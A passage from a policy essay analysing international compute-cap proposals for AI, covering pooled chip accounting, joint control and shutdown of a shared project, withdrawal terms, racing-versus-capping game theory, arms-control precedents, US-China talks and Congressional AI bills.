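The draft does not list starting a training run as a major decision. Adopting a general policy on when to build more capable systems would take two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy, the United States could apparently approve an individual run by itself. For people who worry about losing control of AI, this is the wrong place to relax the rule, because a model may become dangerous during training, long before anyone votes on deploying it. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter because it requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run before it starts, even when the run is below the cap.

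### Counting a pooled facility

The proposals for joint projects mostly concern a per-run cap. A per-entity cap needs extra rules on whether the project's chips count toward any company's or country's total and, if so, whose.

Suppose states A, B and C may each hold 2 million H100-equivalents, and each contributes 1 million to a joint facility. If the facility is exempt, each state can still keep 2 million at home. If the facility's chips count toward the caps of the states that contributed them, each state can keep only 1 million at home.

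The location of the chips also matters. The last column below assumes that the project collapses and each state keeps the chips on its territory.

| Counting rule and location | Each state's chips outside the project | Total for the three states | Holdings of A, B and C after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt, all in A | 2 million | 9 million | 5, 2 and 2 million |
| Counted by contribution, all in A | 1 million | 6 million | 4, 1 and 1 million |
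| Exempt, divided equally | 2 million | 9 million | 3, 3 and 3 million |
| Counted by contribution, divided equally | 1 million | 6 million | 2, 2 and 2 million |

Counting chips by contribution makes a single site more dangerous for B and C, because they would have sent half of their own chips to A. If A seized the facility, it would have four times as many chips as either of them, compared with two and a half times under the exemption. Dividing the facility equally among the states solves this. With both rules in place, every state would be exactly at its cap if the project collapsed.

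Under those rules, the project could use chips its members are already allowed to hold, so it would need only permission to combine them and, if there is also a per-run cap, an exemption from that cap. Running at 40% of its peak speed, the facility could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in a little over three months if the three sites could work together without delays. One state with 1 million H100-equivalents would need almost ten months.

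Counting by contribution has a loophole if every state gets the same cap. Ten small states with hardly any chips could join and lend the project their unused allowances of 2 million H100-equivalents each. The facility could then grow from 3 million to 23 million without any member exceeding its cap. To prevent this, the treaty would need a separate limit on the project.

Counting rented chips toward both their owner and their user makes sense for companies. The same rule would prohibit this joint facility, since all 3 million H100-equivalents would count toward each state that could use them. To allow it, a treaty would have to treat joint control differently from ordinary access, which would be reasonable only if no member could use the whole facility without the others' consent.

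### Who can run the model

Forethought would enforce joint control partly through encryption. If technically feasible, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. With three founders, at least two would have to agree.

This protects a stored copy better than one in use. To run the model, chips need its parameters in a usable form, so a government that controlled the building might copy them there. Forethought would therefore place half of the project's compute outside the United States and let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres. An off-switch would disable the chips but wouldn't erase a copy somebody had already taken. In the example, state A would still have 1 million H100-equivalents at home to run a stolen model on, so the project would have to inspect its members' own data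 centres as a safeguard.

Deciding who may use the switch involves a trade-off. Suppose each of the three governments has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the project, and that these chances are independent. If one government controls it, the risk of abuse is 10%. If any two can act together, the risk is

3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8%,

and if all three must agree, it is 0.1%. But if each can shut the project down alone, there is a 27% chance that at least one would be willing to misuse that power, perhaps to extract money or concessions. For a project this dangerous, that is probably a good bargain, because an unnecessary shutdown does much less harm than a seizure of power. It would be a worse one if hospitals and banks in all three countries had come to depend on the project's models.

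### When a member leaves

A state that leaves the joint project may take chips, a copy of the model, or scientists who know how to build another. Forethought's draft treaty has no rule for withdrawal. MAGIC's ban on similar work would cover departing scientists, but a government that had just left would have little reason to enforce it.

Scher and colleagues propose strict terms for leaving their agreement, which a joint project could borrow. A country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence after leaving, other members could sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort.

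In the example, C would lose all its large clusters, while A and B would still have 2 million H100-equivalents each. That would stop C from leaving to race ahead, but it would also stop C from leaving if A and B were abusing the project. The threat to leave may be the best protection a minority member has.

A milder rule would let C keep the chips on its territory, up to its cap and under continued inspection, but not keep a copy of the model. The project's limit would fall by C's contribution, so A and B couldn't replace the missing chips. This would preserve the balance between the states, but it relies on C to keep admitting inspectors. North Korea is a discouraging precedent, since it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

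Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site for MAGIC because it is stable and has good relations with both the United States and China. Hosting the infrastructure in a neutral country makes seizure by a member less likely, but it gives a small country physical control of something the great powers badly want.

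### Power inside the only legal project

The rest of the world may find it hard to resist the only project legally allowed to exceed a cap, even if several countries share it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* compares a shared project with one led by a single country. Other states could threaten that country with war, or refuse to sell it essential parts for making chips, until it gave them access to its models. A group of governments would be stronger, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside to oppose it.

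Forethought answers that the members would restrain each other, because each would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a project that needs the agreement of several leaders is safer than one controlled by a single leader, who might be an exception.

That is a good argument against giving the project to one country, but the 2.8% in the example depends on real joint control. If all the chips were in country A and A could seize them, the risk would return to 10%, whatever the voting rules. The governments' choices also may not be independent. They might restrain each other in disputes among themselves and still agree to use the project against everyone else.

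Miotti claims that MAGIC would put powerful AI under "democratic oversight". In some countries, government control would make the project more accountable than a private company, but Miotti includes China among the members and doesn't explain how voters or parliaments would supervise the institution. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies for this reason, but admits that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict, which a joint project is meant to prevent.

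Concentrating the research also has a drawback for safety. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress than one institution. They suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Several laboratories are less likely to all make the same mistake, but they give thieves more places to steal a model from.

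Countries outside the project would depend largely on its promises. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would offer those in good standing a share of the profits, limited access to models, and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. It would reserve 10% of its shares for these countries, dividing half equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of all shares. Forethought acknowledges that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to letting one country make all the decisions.

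## Adopting a cap alone or together with rivals

A government can adopt a compute cap before its rivals do, adopt one and drop it if they don't follow, or wait until they agree to adopt one too. The best choice depends largely on what each country thinks it would gain by winning an AI race.

### Going first

Miotti wanted one major country to begin. *Taking control*, written for Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, proposed that the American or British government prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP, build the means to halt a run quickly, and then draft a treaty. A second summit would consider the treaty after six months, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. No major country adopted a cap on that schedule.

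Because American companies were training the most advanced models, Britain could have adopted a cap first without giving up much, but its cap would have stopped few dangerous training runs. An American cap would stop many more, but the United States would also give up much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching the current frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond that superintelligence is.

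How much a country gives up by going first also depends on how low the cap is. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop American companies from training any new frontier model, while one of 10^27 would have stopped no publicly known training run up to July 2026. The higher cap is far easier to adopt alone, but a country that gives up so little may not persuade others to follow.

### A pause that may end

Aguirre would also have the United States act first. The executive branch would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same and tell them that the American pause may end if they refuse. The United States would then introduce registration and hardware controls, and negotiate an agreement with China and any other country that makes advanced chips. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stayed out,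 and offer technical help to those that joined.

Aguirre sets no deadline for other countries to respond. That is a weakness, because a pause that slows American companies shrinks their lead. If the lead is six months and Chinese companies keep up their pace, a two-month pause would use up a third of it. After six months, the United States could still resume, but it would have no lead left. A deadline of 60 days, for example, would limit the loss and make the offer clearer.

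### Starting together

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China should lead a joint agreement, and they sketch one way to build up to it in six stages:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration. Among other things, they promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections.
2. Officials set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems and data centres each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
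3. The two countries negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

Neither country has to stop before the other, and each can see whether the other keeps small promises before relying on a large one. But the cap begins only at the fourth stage, so companies could keep training larger models during the first three. Scher and colleagues offer the sequence as an illustration and give no dates. They warn that delay makes a cap harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments may start building secret facilities.

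### When each state prefers to race

A simple model shows why going first is risky. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to cap their AI development or race. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A caps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B caps, A gets 3 by capping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by capping and 2 by racing. A therefore prefers to race whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both capped.

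Trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would do better by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own. A state that adopted a cap alone would get the worst outcome and give the other state no reason to adopt one too.

### When each state prefers restraint

The first table assumes that the winner of the race can control what it builds. Suppose instead that each state that races has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, that the two risks are independent, and that a loss of control is worth −6 to both states. If A races alone, its expected value is

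0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2.

If both race, there is only a 64% chance that neither loses control, so each can expect

0.64 × 2 + 0.36 × (−6) ≈ −0.9.

| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A caps | 3, 3 | −1.2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1.2 | −0.9, −0.9 |

Now A prefers to cap if B does, because 3 is better than 2. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because −0.9 is slightly better than −1.2. This is an assurance game, in which each state will cap if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, A should cap if it thinks B is more than about 24% likely to do so.

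The size of the risk determines which game the states are in. With these values, a state prefers to race whatever its rival does if the chance of losing control is below 10%. Between 10% and 25%, it prefers to cap only if its rival does too. Above 25%, it prefers to cap even if its rival races, because joining the race would add more danger than advantage. The percentages depend on the invented values, but they show how two governments with similar interests could disagree about going first because they estimate the risk differently.

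Scher and colleagues call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and regard the incentive to cheat as an illusion, so the first table does not apply on their view. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. Aguirre argues that both countries must first decide for themselves not to build superintelligence, and that an agreement would then assure each that the other was not building it either. Aguirre adds that major powers have seldom been stopped from developing technology they badly wanted. This suggests that persuading governments of the danger matters more than the wording of a treaty.

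### What inspections and conditions change

Inspections serve different purposes in the two games. In the assurance game, they mainly reassure each side about the other. A government that sees only a 10% chance that its rival will comply would race, but it would adopt a cap if inspections raised its estimate to 50%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if getting caught has consequences. Suppose the treaty lets A resume development if it catches B cheating, and let d be the chance that A finds out in time. B gets 4 if it cheats successfully and 2 if A resumes, so cheating is worth

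4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d.

If d is above 50%, that is less than the 3 that B gets by complying. If sanctions take another point from a cheater, d only needs to be above a third. Finding out in time is the hard part, because a million H100s at full use could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 12 days.

The same arithmetic applies to Aguirre's conditional pause. Refusing to follow is worth 4 to China if the United States keeps its cap anyway, but only 2 if the United States resumes. Following is worth 3. China therefore does better by following if it thinks resumption is more than 50% likely, and a fixed deadline is more convincing than a statement that the pause "may" end.

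However, a government that is very afraid of AI can't easily threaten to drop its cap and join the race. If it puts the chance of losing control of AI at 30%, it would rather keep the cap, and its rival may know that. Such a government needs another way to pressure countries that refuse a cap, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues rely on denying them chips and, as a last resort, on force.

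### Which countries must join first

A treaty can remove the risk of capping alone by binding nobody until the important countries have ratified it, but Miotti's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, takes effect 60 days after any two states ratify it. Two countries with no large data centres could bring it into force. The United States and Britain could also do so, leaving China free to exceed the cap.

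Requiring too many ratifications can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years later it still isn't in force. A compute treaty might reasonably take effect once it has been ratified by the United States, China and enough other countries to cover 90% of the world's AI chips. That would protect the first countries to ratify without giving every small state a veto.

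Under Miotti's draft, a country may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". It must explain those events and give six months' notice, which gives the other countries time to respond. But the draft doesn't require the departing country to give up any chips, so it could spend the six months preparing a large training run and start it as soon as its obligations ended. The draft leaves most of the inspection system to later negotiations, so members would initially have little assurance that their rivals were complying.

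The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article on its entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from the date it takes effect. In practice, both the United States and China would have to join, because inspectors from both must approve training runs. A country that leaves would have to give up its large clusters, which makes leaving much less useful to one that wants to race its rivals in AI.

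### Pressure on countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues want to make membership valuable by reserving AI hardware for members. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone else. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest members could stop that too.

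If sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft would let a member use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb facilities to stop a non-member from building superintelligence. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits has that aim, so a country that never signed could risk an attack by training a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The Executive Council would review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

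The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but this promise wouldn't bind non-members. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. Persuading every nuclear power to join would be much safer.

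### What arms control suggests

Scher and colleagues cite earlier treaties as evidence that rivals can agree on numerical limits. They caution that these precedents show only that such provisions are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a cap on a country's total compute. It limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. It also limited each of these ships to 35,000 tons, much as an AI treaty might combine a per-entity cap with a per-run cap. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships that the treaty listed by name.

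Unequal limits can make an agreement easier to reach, since the strongest countries don't have to give up their lead. But many Japanese naval officers resented the lower limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later. The treaty also set no limit on the number of smaller cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. AI companies might respond similarly to a per-run cap, by training many models just below it.

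The ratio would be harder to choose for compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that five American companies owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies about 1.12 million. To reach the 5:3 ratio between the American and Japanese fleets, China could expand to 8.6 million or the American companies could cut back to 1.9 million. The United States would probably reject both options, and China would have little reason to accept the existing ratio of about 13:1.

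The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the precedent for a per-run cap, limited the size of each nuclear test. It didn't take effect until 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on better ways to measure explosions, but both said they would observe the limit in the meantime. This is encouraging for voluntary restraint, although each side accused the other of exceeding the limit. Governments would probably have similar arguments about FLOP if they had to estimate it from outside a data centre.

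START I, signed in 1991, shows how much checking rivals will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy at most 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They exchanged the locations of their weapons, shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. But the treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation and another three to come into force. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a cap chosen at the start of such talks would be almost 20,000 times too high after nine years. Compute negotiators would need to move much faster, or agree on how to update the cap before agreeing on its initial level.

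The warships and nuclear weapons belonged to governments, whereas companies own most AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect, because the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply it to private industry. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, to move chips into monitored facilities, but it would have to compensate the owners.

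### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they haven't agreed to limit compute. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

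The incident channel belongs to the second of the stages that Scher and colleagues describe, but the two countries have not yet issued the detailed joint declaration that would complete the first. A useful next step would be for them to announce large training runs to each other in advance. This would be much less of a burden than a cap and would give each government some practice in checking the other's claims.

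### Proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and their main provisions don't include a fixed cap on FLOP or chips.

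| Bill | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |

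The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. A regulator could use its power over capability growth to slow American companies, possibly by limiting their compute. But most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, and the law could not bind a company that operated only in China. The United States would then be restraining only itself, unless the regulator made the limit depend on what China did.

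The MONITOR Act would work more like a licence. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because it would require approval only for release, a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, whereas a per-run cap would stop the training.

The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, set different rules for developers of different sizes and required independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and overridden some new state laws, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

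Other members of Congress want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Senator John Kennedy planned a bill to require an AI kill switch (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators told Stanciuc in September that neither proposal was advancing, nor was a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

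Even the groups pressing hardest for regulation have asked for less than a cap. In September, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, asked the Senate for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and protection for state laws, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The coalition called these measures a minimum, so it may well support stricter ones, but it evidently didn't think a compute cap was the most useful thing to request.

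Some limits on AI hardware have come from local voters instead. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry on nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These measures restrict building in particular places, so a company can usually build elsewhere.

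Congress could avoid the worst risk of going first by passing a cap that takes effect only once China has adopted an equivalent one and inspectors can check it. American companies would lose nothing if China refused, and China would know exactly what it could get by agreeing. But nobody would have to stop while the two governments argued about what counts as equivalent.
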